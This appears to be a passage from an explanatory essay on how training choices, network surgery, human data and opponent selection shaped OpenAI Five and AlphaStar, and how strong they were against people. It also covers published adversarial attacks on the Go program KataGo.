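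| 20 December | 203,241 | Update to version 7.20, with a changed map |
| 5 April 2019 | 220,076 | Update to version 7.21 |
| 13 April | over 220,000 | Victory over OG |

### Other reasons for the improvement

The August agent had trained on an easier version of the game for about 96% of its updates. Until 18 August, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, which kept delivering healing items and let the team attack almost without pause. At The International, each team had one courier that the enemy could kill. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) rejected the courier change as the reason for the defeats and concluded that the agent needed more training, bug fixes and less hand-written logic.

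Bugs had already been a problem that year. In June, OpenAI (2018) compared training runs before and after a set of fixes. One bug heavily penalized a hero for reaching level 25, so the agent had been learning to avoid an advantage.

In the last few days before The International, the team also made repeated, hurried changes to the learning rate, hoping for a sudden improvement. It later listed the episode among its "bloopers". The August agent may therefore have been weaker than an agent would normally be after 10,000 years of play.

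Another setting that changed was the horizon, roughly how far ahead the agent takes rewards into account:

H = 0.133 seconds / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor and 0.133 seconds is the length of a timestep. The horizon rose from 60 to 840 seconds over the ten months. OpenAI tested the effect by continuing to train copies of a skilled agent with several different horizons, including its original 180 seconds. Longer horizons produced stronger agents, up to the longest OpenAI tried, 6 to 12 minutes. This experiment is better evidence than the history of the main run because all the copies started from the same agent.

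OpenAI's measurements of progress also favored later agents. To draw the skill curve, Berner and colleagues had every version play in the final version of Dota 2, which the early agents had never trained on. The curve turns upwards at around 600 petaflop/s-days. They attribute this partly to buyback and version 7.20, which both arrived at about that point, so earlier agents had to play with an action and a map they did not know. OpenAI acknowledged that the same bias affects its figure that the April agent won 99.9% of its games against the August one.

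More training probably made OpenAI Five stronger, but it is impossible to tell from the history how much of the improvement came from training, because the network, the settings, the rules and the amount of play all changed between the defeats and the victory.

### Surgery

OpenAI kept a single agent in training through all these changes with surgery, which transfers a trained network into a new design or a new version of the game. Without surgery, the team would have had to restart training every week or two. The team moved to the latest update of Dota 2 only eight days before the OG match, which left no time to train a new agent.

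If only the network's design changes, the new policy π̂ should behave exactly like the old policy π:

π̂(o) = π(o) for every observation o

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, introduced transformations of this kind to speed up the training of larger networks. The simplest case is adding units to a layer. Suppose the layer turns an input x into outputs y, which the next layer combines into z:

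y = W₁x + b₁

z = W₂y + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are constants. OpenAI gave the new units random incoming weights but set their outgoing weights to zero. The next layer then ignores them at first:

z_new = W₂y + 0 × y_new + b₂ = z

For example, if two existing units have outputs of 0.4 and 0.7 and outgoing weights of 2 and −1, they contribute 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 to the next layer. Adding a unit with an output of 0.9 and an outgoing weight of 0 leaves the sum at 0.1. If the new unit's output is useful, training moves that weight away from zero. New units need random incoming weights because identical units would receive identical updates and never learn to do different things.

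This does not work for an LSTM, whose units feed back into one another at every timestep. With zero weights, the new units would all stay identical to one another, and with ordinary random weights they would disrupt the old units. OpenAI used small random weights, choosing the largest size that did not noticeably lower the agent's TrueSkill rating.

OpenAI could add new observations with their weights set to zero, but new actions and rules changed the game itself. Wherever possible, it introduced these into a growing share of training games and reverted the change if the agent's rating fell. When OpenAI gave the policy control of buyback all at once, the policy used it worse than the hand-written rule had. The agent then began adapting its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback.

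For each surgery, OpenAI also had to set the learning rate to zero for several hours so that Adam, its optimizer, could gather new statistics. Past opponents needed the same surgery as the current agent, and an error would have made them permanently weaker and less useful for training.

In *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019) automated the choice of which parameters to keep. When they added 12 observations per hero to the network that beat OG, their method transferred 98.68% of the parameters.

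Berner and colleagues estimate that training from scratch after each of about twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of ten. They call the comparison naive, since they would have made fewer changes if each one had required two months of retraining.

### What surgery may have cost

Surgery preserved the agent's skill at each change, but OpenAI Five eventually levelled off below Rerun's skill. Berner and colleagues leave open how to continue such a long run without harming its final performance. Raiman and colleagues likewise say that resuming training without disrupting the transferred weights is an open problem. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes such reuse of trained agents, including OpenAI's surgery, as ad hoc and not widely applicable.

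Later research on loss of plasticity offers a possible explanation. A network that trains for a long time on changing data can gradually lose its ability to learn. *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simulated ant that learned to walk using PPO, the same algorithm as OpenAI Five. As the ground's friction kept changing, the agent at first adjusted its gait but became worse at adapting over time. *FIRE* (2026) lists signs of the problem, including units that stop responding and weights that keep growing, and notes that networks trained in stages often generalize worse than those trained from scratch.

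Self-play can cause this even if the rules stay fixed, because the agent's own learning changes the data. *AltNet* (2025) cites evidence that resetting a network can restore its ability to learn. Rerun was in effect a complete reset, so its success fits this explanation. But Berner and colleagues report none of the usual signs for OpenAI Five, and the low learning rate late in training could also have slowed its learning. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) found that raising a decayed learning rate can recover some of the lost ability, which would not require starting over.

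OpenAI also found that leftover parameters had slightly weakened the network. OpenAI's tools could not easily remove parts of the network, so 128 parameters remained from an abandoned experiment with team spirit, the setting for how much heroes share rewards. When a team member set all 128 to zero, the new version won about 55% of games against the old one. Training had not produced this improvement, perhaps because the change barely affected the detailed reward.

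Introducing changes gradually seems to have helped in one case. OpenAI added the Divine Rapier, a powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies, after OpenAI Five had trained for months, and the agents had no obvious trouble with it. When OpenAI tried including the item from the beginning in Rerun, the agents' skill began to fall as they started using it. Skill kept rising when the team repeated the experiment without the item.

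### Rerun

OpenAI started training Rerun from scratch on 18 May 2019 to check that its final code and settings could reproduce OpenAI Five's skill. Berner and colleagues give both 12 June and 12 July as the end date. The July date must be right, since they also report that training took two months and that they changed settings on day 42.

Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. OpenAI then stopped the run, although Rerun was still improving and some planned changes to its settings had not yet been made.

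| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 180 days over ten months | About two months |
| Optimizer compute (petaflop/s-days) | 820 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Match time | About 45,000 years | About 7,400 years (estimate) |
| CPUs running games | 80,000 to 172,800 | 51,200 |
| Batch size (timesteps) | 983,040 to 3,145,728 | 983,040 |
| Parameters | 43 million, later 159 million | 159 million |

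OpenAI did not publish a total for Rerun's experience, but the number of versions gives an estimate. Each version stood for 32 gradient steps, and the latest one that Berner and colleagues mention is number 56,000:

56,000 × 32 × 983,040 timesteps × 0.133 seconds ≈ 7,400 years

OpenAI Five's own figures give almost the same estimate. After The International, it collected about 50 years of play per petaflop/s-day with a network of nearly the same size. At that rate, Rerun's 150 petaflop/s-days would correspond to 7,500 years. The estimate could be too low, because Rerun would have reached about version 70,000, or 9,300 years, if it kept up its earlier pace until 12 July. It could also be twice the true match time if the optimizers learned from both teams in each match.

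Even at 9,300 years, Rerun had about a fifth of OpenAI Five's experience. It used fewer machines, collected experience at roughly two-thirds of OpenAI Five's daily rate, and never used a batch size larger than OpenAI Five's smallest. Rerun still became the stronger agent, despite less parallel play.

### Why less experience produced a stronger agent

Rerun's advantage came partly from what the team had learned during the long run. OpenAI Five made over 90,000 updates with the smaller network, trained under rules that later changed, and was used to test settings that did not work. Rerun started with the results of that work, including a simpler schedule of settings. Berner and colleagues point out that Rerun could not have existed without the lessons from OpenAI Five. Developing the system and training Rerun took about 970 petaflop/s-days in total, compared with 150 for Rerun alone.

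The comparison therefore shows that total experience alone does not determine an agent's strength, but not which difference between the two runs mattered most. To isolate the effect of surgery, OpenAI would have needed to train two agents for the same length of time with the same final settings, and put only one through the earlier changes.

Rerun's own progress is cleaner evidence that more experience helps, because its network, its batch size and the game stayed the same.

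| Day | Policy version | Match time (estimate) | TrueSkill | Change that began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 15,000 | 2,000 years | 210 | Team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8 |
| 20 | 23,000 | 3,100 years | 232 | Horizon from 180 to 360 seconds |
| 33 | 43,000 | 5,700 years | 245 | Bonus for random actions cut to a tenth |
| 42 | 54,000 | 7,200 years | 258 | Learning rate cut to a tenth |

Rerun's skill rose throughout, but not at a steady rate. Between days 13 and 20, it gained about 21 points per thousand years of play. The rate fell to 5 points between days 20 and 33, then rose to 9 after OpenAI reduced the bonus for random actions. That bonus encourages an agent to try alternatives early in training, but later it keeps the agent from consistently choosing its best action. Some of the late improvement may therefore have come from the smaller bonus rather than more play.

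The final learning-rate cut may have had a similar effect. On day 42, Rerun's rating was only 4 points above that of the version that beat OG (254). With that gap, the stronger agent would win about two-thirds of games. A 98% win rate would normally require a gap of about 20 points. Either Rerun improved a great deal in its last two weeks, or the rating scale understated its lead. Most of the reference agents came from OpenAI Five's own history, so neither the ratings nor the head-to-head games show how Rerun would have done against people.

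OpenAI stopped Rerun while it was still improving, so its plateau is unknown. Rerun used a smaller fleet and still passed the level at which OpenAI Five had stalled, but the run doesn't show whether a larger fleet, starting from the same finished code, would have reached a higher level.

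## AlphaStar's experiments on human data and choice of opponents

OpenAI's small experiments varied how much experience an agent received and how fresh that experience was. DeepMind's small AlphaStar experiments instead varied what the agent knew before self-play began and which opponents it faced. Most of the AlphaStar runs used the same number of timesteps, so they show how much the choice of training games matters when the amount of play is fixed.

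Vinyals and colleagues used one map and one match-up, Protoss against Protoss, and stopped training after 10 billion timesteps. At the speed of AlphaStar's learner, that takes about 56 hours, a nineteenth of the 44-day run. The 10 billion timesteps amount to roughly 60 or 120 years of match time, depending on whether the count includes reused timesteps. Only main agents trained, except in the experiments on the league itself. In the standard setting, main agents played half their games in self-play and half in prioritized fictitious self-play, which favors the past versions an agent finds hardest to beat.

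DeepMind estimated each agent's strength from 11,000 games against a fixed set of test agents. Seventeen of these had trained to follow particular strategies, such as building flying units early, and 40 were early main agents and league exploiters from the full league. The results gave an Elo rating, which predicts the chance that an agent rated r₁ beats one rated r₂:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂) / 400))

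A lead of 100 points means winning 56% of games, and a lead of 400 points means winning 73%. A bot that never acts is rated zero. The game's built-in "very easy" bot scores 418, and its "elite" bot scores 603.

The ratings predict the results of individual pairings only roughly. By the rating formula, the imitation policy, rated 936, should beat the elite bot in 70% of games, but DeepMind measured 87% to 96%.

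### Human data

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without self-play | 936 |
| Self-play starting from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| Also a penalty for straying from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| Also plans taken from human games | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent ended up far weaker than the very easy bot. The imitation policy was much stronger even before any self-play. Lead author Oriol Vinyals said in a statement printed by Smithsonian Magazine that imitation alone had achieved more than the team had thought possible. *SCC* (2020), which describes another StarCraft II agent, reports a similar result, with an imitation policy that beat the elite bot in 97% of games.

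Self-play added only 84 Elo points to the imitation policy when nothing kept the agent close to human play. Over the same number of timesteps, it added 604 points when the agent was penalized for diverging from the imitation policy and given plans taken from human games.

Vinyals and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the same exploration problem that makes Banshees hard to discover. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first tries air units, so training makes it less likely to try them again.

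Playing more games is a poor way to find strategies that require several correct decisions. At about 1,600 timesteps per game, 10 billion timesteps is about six million games. Suppose an air strategy needs six correct decisions, and an untrained agent makes each of them in 1% of games. If the decisions are independent, the agent makes all six in one game in a trillion, so even 600 million games would almost certainly not include the whole strategy. An imitation policy that makes each decision half the time would play it in one game in 64, or about 100,000 of the six million.

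Starting from imitation is not enough, because self-play soon concentrates on whichever strategy improves fastest and neglects the rest. The penalty and the plans keep the agent practising strategies it would not choose on its own.

DeepMind added these measures one at a time, so the table does not show how much the plans would have helped without the penalty. The penalty's value also depends on how good the imitation policy is. Han and colleagues at Tencent had a weaker imitation policy than DeepMind's, and they argue that holding their main agent close to it slowed improvement. They added a penalty, applied only in the first four minutes of each game, for moving away from the agent's own policy of about 12 hours earlier. The agent then improved much faster.

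The rating of 149 does not show that self-play from scratch fails in StarCraft II, because that agent had a small training budget and, without human plans to follow, learned only from wins and losses. OpenAI Five also started from random parameters, but it had a detailed reward and trained for far longer.

### Self-play and forgetting

DeepMind also compared four ways of choosing opponents, with all four agents using human data in the same way. To measure forgetting, DeepMind took each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged this over training.

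| Opponents | Elo | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Mostly difficult past versions (prioritized) | 1,273 | 70% |
| Only the current version (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half prioritized, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

Pure self-play was almost as strong as the mixture by Elo. The mixture's 21-point lead corresponds to winning 51% of games, and a second pair of training runs might have reversed it. But at least one past version of the self-play agent typically beat it in more than half of their games.

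Fictitious self-play avoided this problem but learned slowly, probably because the agent played many games against opponents it could already beat. Favoring difficult opponents added 130 points. The mixture learned rapidly, like self-play, and also did well against past versions.

These runs were short, so they provide limited evidence about forgetting. If DeepMind saved a copy every 2 billion timesteps, as in the full league, each agent had only about five past versions by the end. The measure of forgetting also compares each agent with its own past versions, so 69% for a weak agent is not directly comparable to 71% for a strong one.

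An agent can get better against its current opponent while forgetting how to beat earlier ones because StarCraft II is partly non-transitive, meaning that strategy A can beat B and B can beat C, yet A can lose to C. Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case. An agent that plays rock learns to beat itself with paper, then scissors, then rock again, so it makes no overall progress even though each version beats the one before it.

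In most games, skill matters as well. In a hypothetical game with three strategies, an early attack beats rapid expansion, expansion beats heavy defense, and defense beats an early attack. The better strategy raises a player's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, and each new version of the agent gains 5 points through greater skill. Version 1 attacks early, version 2 defends, and version 3 expands.

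- Version 3 beats version 2 in 50 + 30 + 5 = 85% of games.
- Version 3 beats version 1 in only 50 − 30 + 10 = 30% of games, although it is more skilled.

A rating based on many different opponents would rise as an agent's skill grew and would largely average out its strategic weaknesses. This may be why pure self-play had a high Elo in DeepMind's experiment even though it did poorly against past versions.

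Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, give a mathematical version of this argument. They write φ(v, w) for agent v's advantage over agent w, and prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of two parts:

φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w)

The first part is transitive, so each agent has a single skill level, f. The second is cyclic, meaning that an agent's advantages over some opponents balance its disadvantages against others, so c averages to zero over all opponents. Self-play works well when the transitive part dominates, because beating the latest version then means beating all the earlier ones too. When the cyclic part is large, an agent can keep beating its latest version without improving overall. In two games about dividing limited resources among several contests, Balduzzi and colleagues found that training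 against a population of opponents greatly outperformed self-play.

More recent evidence suggests that well-tuned self-play can work in some of these games. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, did 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves. The games were small enough that the researchers could calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent could exploit each agent. Methods based on fictitious play and related ideas did not outperform PPO and two similar algorithms in self-play.

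Their explanation is that these algorithms limit the size of each update and keep the policy from becoming too predictable. AlphaStar's penalty for straying from human play may have had a similar stabilizing effect, as well as preserving useful strategies. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their five games are similar, that they tested only one version of each competing method, and that training lasted only 10 million timesteps. The results cast doubt on whether fictitious self-play is generally needed, but do not show that AlphaStar could have done without it.

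### Exploiters and cycles

To test the league, DeepMind started with main agents alone, then added main exploiters, which look for weaknesses in the main agents, and finally league exploiters, which look for weaknesses in the whole league.

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

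The total gain of 284 points means a main agent from the complete league would beat one trained without exploiters in about 67% of games. The other measure, relative population performance, compares whole leagues. Each league plays the mixture of its agents that does best against the other league's best mixture, and the measure is the expected result. For example, a league that can only play rock scores 50% on average against rock, paper and scissors if draws count as half, but its relative population performance against a league with all three is zero, because that league would always play paper. The rise from 6% to 62% therefore suggests that exploiters made the league much harder to exploit.

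The Elo gain may be less impressive than it looks. Twenty of the test agents were early league exploiters, so main agents that had trained against league exploiters had already faced similar opponents. If the limit of 10 billion timesteps applied to each agent separately, the complete league also played several times as many games as the main agents alone.

In the 44-day run, DeepMind counted cycles of three agents in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million cycles included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Exploiters made up most of the league, which would produce some difference. The league had almost 900 agents, of which about 260 were copies of main agents, so about 118 million possible groups of three included an exploiter and 2.8 million did not. Cycles occurred in about one in 40 of the groups with an exploiter,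 but only one in 14,000 of the others.

Newer main agents consistently beat older ones. When DeepMind calculated which mixture of agents was hardest to exploit at each point in training, it consisted mostly of recent versions. One agent entered the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later because newer agents were better in every respect. Main exploiters also became less successful over time, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust. Han and colleagues instead conclude that DeepMind should have used some of the exploiters' computing power differently, since the exploiters could rarely catch up.

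The small number of cycles among main agents reflects how they were trained rather than StarCraft II itself. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) point out that each agent was trained to beat its predecessors. They also prove that a ten-minute game of StarCraft II allows cycles of at least 2^36,000 strategies. In the proof, each player signals its strategy through harmless movements, and the two players then act out a prearranged result for that pair of strategies. Nobody would play like this, but the proof shows that no league could cover every possible cycle.

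A league may not need to. Czarnecki and colleagues propose that cycles are most common at middling skill and rarer among the strongest strategies, like a spinning top that is widest in the middle. They tested this by sampling about 1,000 strategies in each of several small games, such as Connect Four. A simple learning program repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with a strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling, but populations above a certain size almost always reached the best strategies.

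If StarCraft II has the same shape, an agent that starts from human play begins above many of the cycles and needs fewer kinds of opponents. Human data may therefore have helped pure self-play reach 1,519. DeepMind compared the ways of choosing opponents only in agents trained with human data, so it is unclear how much more the choice would have mattered without that data.

### Equal amounts of experience, unequal agents

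Agents trained for the same number of timesteps ranged from 149 to 1,540 Elo depending on how they used human data, and from 1,143 to 1,540 depending on which opponents they trained against. The number of years played is therefore a poor predictor of an agent's strength unless the starting point and opponents are also the same.

None of the experiments varied the number of parallel matches, so they cannot show whether AlphaStar needed 16,000 per agent or could have reached the same strength more slowly with fewer. They also do not show whether the differences would have lasted. Fictitious self-play might have caught up in a longer run, and forgetting might have become more harmful as the number of past versions grew.

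An attempt by Han and colleagues at Tencent to reproduce the league suggests how scale and the choice of opponents interact. Their system generated new experience at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and trained on data at 1/30 of AlphaStar's rate, reusing each piece about five times. In several attempts with a league like DeepMind's, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days. They suspected that the agents were not exploring enough.

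They then trained six more imitation policies on human games that featured particular units or tactics, and used them as starting points for new exploiters. Some exploiters also continued training from earlier versions instead of restarting from an imitation policy each time. In week-long tests on the same hardware, the exploiters used a wider range of units and the main agent became stronger. *SCC* likewise gives the need for both strength and diversity as the main reason StarCraft II agents require so much computing power.

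More varied opponents can apparently make up for some of the difference in scale. But Han and colleagues never ran the original league design at DeepMind's scale, and their system also had a smaller network, a weaker imitation policy and only one race, so a lack of experience may not have been the only cause of its early failures. DeepMind's larger league did not guarantee varied play. In the games against people that Han and colleagues examined, AlphaStar's Zerg agent built the same four unit types in every match against another Zerg player.

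## How strong the agents were against people

The ratings in both projects' experiments came from games against other programs, so they do not show how the agents compared with people. OpenAI and DeepMind tested the agents against people in several kinds of matches. A few games against champions show how well an agent can play at its best, and many games against anonymous players show its average strength. An agent can do well in both and still have a weakness that an opponent could find by studying the agent and playing it repeatedly.

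### OpenAI Five against professional teams

OpenAI Five lost five of its eight games against strong teams in August 2018, then won all twelve games that Berner and colleagues list for the following months.

| Date | Opponent | Won | Lost | Length of games (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators and a former professional | 2 | 1 | 22 to 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 | 17 to 49 |
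| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese veterans | 0 | 2 | 46 to 52 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 | 32 to 49 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 | 24 to 28 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 | 17 to 32 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2 | 0 | 21 to 38 |

An agent that was only as good as its opponents would win twelve games in a row about once in 4,000 attempts. OpenAI Five was therefore almost certainly better than these teams at the restricted game they played. The list is weaker evidence about the version that beat OG, because training continued between matches and that version played only two of the games.

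All five defeats lasted more than 35 minutes. Berner and colleagues explain that early agents looked for large fights from the start, which either won the game quickly or left them too far behind to recover. The later agent could also avoid fights and gather resources when it was losing.

gwern pointed out that OG never pushed the agent hard enough to show whether it still played badly when it was behind. An OpenAI staff member recalled, in a Reddit Q&A started by their colleague nadipity, that the network's estimate of its chance of winning the first game reached 95% while most of the staff still thought the match looked even. Soon afterwards the agent won a decisive fight. In the second game, it was destroying buildings inside OG's base after 17 minutes, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*.

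Earlier games show how much the result depended on the choice of heroes. On 5 August 2018, OpenAI Five won twice with heroes its own program had selected, after predicting a 95% and a 76% chance of victory. For the third game, OpenAI let the audience choose the agent's heroes, and they deliberately picked a bad team. OpenAI reports that the predicted chance of winning was 2.9% before play began, and the agent lost. A match in which each side selects its own heroes therefore also tests the selection program. Irpan (2019) noted that this program relied on the small hero pool, and that a full pool would require a learned method.

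### Four days of public games

OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its one-on-one bot. To find out whether they could also beat OpenAI Five, its five-player agent, it let anyone play against the agent online from 18 to 21 April 2019, in an event called the Arena. Irpan expected somebody to find a trick that the agent could not handle.

In total, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five, which won 7,215 (99.4%). Its 42 losses were to 29 different teams. People abandoned 3,140 of the games that OpenAI counted as wins, some of them right after hero selection. Leaving out these games lowers the win rate to 99.0% (4,075 of 4,117).

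People first beat OpenAI Five after 459 games and more than six hours, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won that game in 45 minutes. The 115 players who beat the agent had an average rating of 6,500, well above the roughly 5,000 that OpenAI gives for the top 5% of players.

One team won ten games in a row, almost a quarter of all the human victories. The other 28 winning teams had 32 wins between them, so few of them could repeat their success. ONE Esports describes how the ten-game winners did it:

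- They avoided team fights and attacked buildings in whichever lane the agent had left undefended, a tactic called split-pushing.
- They killed the agent's creeps, the small computer-controlled soldiers that march towards the enemy base, before these could arrive. Buildings in a base take much less damage when no enemy creeps are nearby.
- They used invisibility, which the agent handled badly, to attack buildings and escape.
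- They bought items that do extra damage to buildings and destroyed the main one before the agent came back to defend it.

The agent could not adapt to this strategy, because OpenAI used a fixed copy of the network and did not train it on the Arena games. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* observes that teams could keep using whatever had worked. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats hand-written bots. The results support him, since players shared the agent's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord and still almost always lost. But a skilled team could beat the agent reliably after less than four days of practice.

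Brockman attributed part of the weakness to the hand-written rules, which more training would not change. He thought the agent could learn to deal with invisibility, but it had not done so in 45,000 years of match time. People spent 10.7 years playing in the Arena, a total that apparently counts each player separately and includes games played alongside the agent. Self-play produced about that much experience every 12 minutes, counting each of a team's five heroes separately.

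The Arena players had far less experience than the agent, but they tried things that copies of the agent did not try against each other. One of OpenAI's developers gave a related example in nadipity's thread. The agent was very good at coordinated fights, and in training it had only faced opponents that could defend equally well, so it greatly underestimated how well a five-hero attack would work against people.

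### AlphaStar against professionals and on the ladder

AlphaStar played its first professionals in December 2018, winning five games against Dario "TLO" Wünsch and five against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. TLO was not playing the race he uses professionally. This early version also had looser limits on how often it could act than later versions, and it did not need to move a camera around the map. In a further game, MaNa beat a prototype that had to use the camera.

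Seeing everything at once helps an agent, though one game is not enough to tell whether the camera made the difference. In Vinyals and colleagues' tests of agents trained only by imitation, the version without a camera beat the game's elite bot in 96% of games, compared with 87% for the version with one.

DeepMind tested the 2019 version on Battle.net, the official online service, which matches players of similar strength and updates their ratings after each game. This version used an in-game camera view and played all three races.

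| Version | Games per race | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30 | Average rating 3,699, above 84% of players |
| After 27 days of league training | 60 | Within the top 0.5% |
| After 44 days | 30 | Protoss 6,275, Terran 6,048, Zerg 5,835; above 99.8% of players |

These results are good evidence that league training made the agent much stronger against people, not only against the programs it trained with. They are weaker evidence of how much the last 17 days of training added, because the agent's rating after 27 days was probably too low. DeepMind stopped testing that version while its rating was still rising, because players had worked out who they were facing.

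Thirty games also give only a rough rating. Vinyals and colleagues calculated the final ratings from Blizzard's formula, which is approximately

P(win) = Φ(rating difference / 568)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the opponents were evenly matched with AlphaStar, each rating has a standard error of about 130 points. The gap of 440 points between Protoss and Zerg is probably real, but the order of Terran and its neighbours could be due to chance.

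To check their method, the researchers applied it to TLO's 200 most recent games. It gave him a rating of 6,334, compared with the 6,336 that Battle.net reported. The formula predicts that TLO would win 54% of games against AlphaStar's Protoss agent and 81% against its Zerg agent. AlphaStar was therefore much better than almost all players, but these games do not show that it was better than the best professionals.

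AlphaStar's online matches also provide little evidence of how easily someone could exploit it. It played under anonymous accounts, using several in the final test, and the matchmaking service chose its opponents. An opponent who noticed a strange habit usually had no second game in which to exploit it, and did not know which earlier games to study. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

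### Were the matches fair?

Critics of both projects argued that some of the agents' success came from physical advantages rather than better decisions. OpenAI Five's average reaction time of 217 milliseconds was slightly shorter than human reaction times in laboratory tests. Berner and colleagues think that people react more slowly during a real match, which would make the agent's advantage larger. In nadipity's thread, a developer replied that speed mattered less than that nothing surprised the agent. When both sides raced for something they expected, such as a bonus that appears at a fixed time, the human almost always won.

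OpenAI Five also read the state of the game directly, while a person has to move the camera and click on units to get the same information. One player complained on Reddit that the agent could calculate exactly how much damage a combination of spells would do.

OpenAI Five lacked some information that people have. For example, it could not see the area covered by a damaging spell called Shrapnel, so its heroes walked into it and left only after they began to lose health. Berner and colleagues accept that the two sides saw the game differently, but do not believe this significantly distorted the comparison.

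The most serious objection concerned the limit of 17 heroes, which allows 6,188 possible teams of five, or 0.004% of the 168 million possible with all 117. OpenAI had also left out items that control extra units, to keep the system simpler. One commenter in gwern's thread argued that professionals had no reason to practise this version of the game. Another pointed out that the missing heroes included those best suited to split-pushing, the usual answer to an early attack by all five heroes.

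The Arena results are some evidence for that second argument, since the most successful team won by split-pushing even without those heroes. The limit may therefore have both made the game smaller and hidden a weakness.

OpenAI's developers replied that the agent could learn more heroes. In the version with 25 heroes, it played the new ones at about the 95th percentile of players. A smaller experiment with about 80 heroes suggested that much of what the agent had learned carried over to new ones, although the developers said they had not fully validated this. These results make it plausible that an agent could play the full game, but at a level well below OG's.

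AlphaStar avoided many of these objections because it played the full game. DeepMind limited it to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It averaged 200 to 259 actions a minute, depending on the race, compared with 234 to 317 for people, and its peak rates were also lower. These counts are hard to compare because a program can carry out a different precise action at every step. AlphaStar could also select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can.

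Faster actions do not seem to explain AlphaStar's strength. In the small experiments, halving the limit on actions changed its Elo rating only from 1,540 to 1,536, while doubling or removing the limit lowered it to about 1,400. The researchers suggest that an agent without a tight limit spends its training refining its control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies.

AlphaStar reacted more slowly than OpenAI Five. It needed about 110 milliseconds to process an observation and act, and it waited an average of 370 milliseconds between observations. If those waits were all equal, an unexpected event would go unnoticed for an average of 185 milliseconds, and the total delay would average nearly 300 milliseconds. Because the waits varied, the true average was longer.

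TLO, who advised DeepMind on these limits, wrote that AlphaStar had excellent control but "doesn't feel superhuman". When he attacked in several places at once, it sometimes missed something. His judgment is informed, but he was on the team and is an author of the paper.

Unequal conditions make it harder to rank the agents against people, but they matter less for judging the effect of training. OpenAI Five already had direct access to game data and a small hero pool when it lost in August 2018, so those advantages cannot explain why it won in 2019.

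### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The best evidence on whether enormous amounts of self-play make an agent hard to exploit comes from Go, in which players take turns placing stones and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned through self-play much as AlphaZero did and plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo.

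The attacking program started from random parameters and played against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attack tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, and a simple rule stopped it. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the protected version. This attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

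This attack won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker was a weak Go player that amateurs could beat. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and used it without a computer to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

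Self-play should remove weaknesses that a copy of the agent can easily find and exploit, but a copy that misjudges rings of stones will rarely build a trap around them, so the situation rarely comes up in training. More training did not remove the weakness either. The attack on the final version of KataGo also worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, even though KataGo had become much stronger over the remaining three-quarters.

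In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each one. The table shows how often these attackers won when the defending program examined 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Adding ring positions to KataGo's self-play games | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker, then training KataGo to beat it | 42% |
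| Replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer | 78% |

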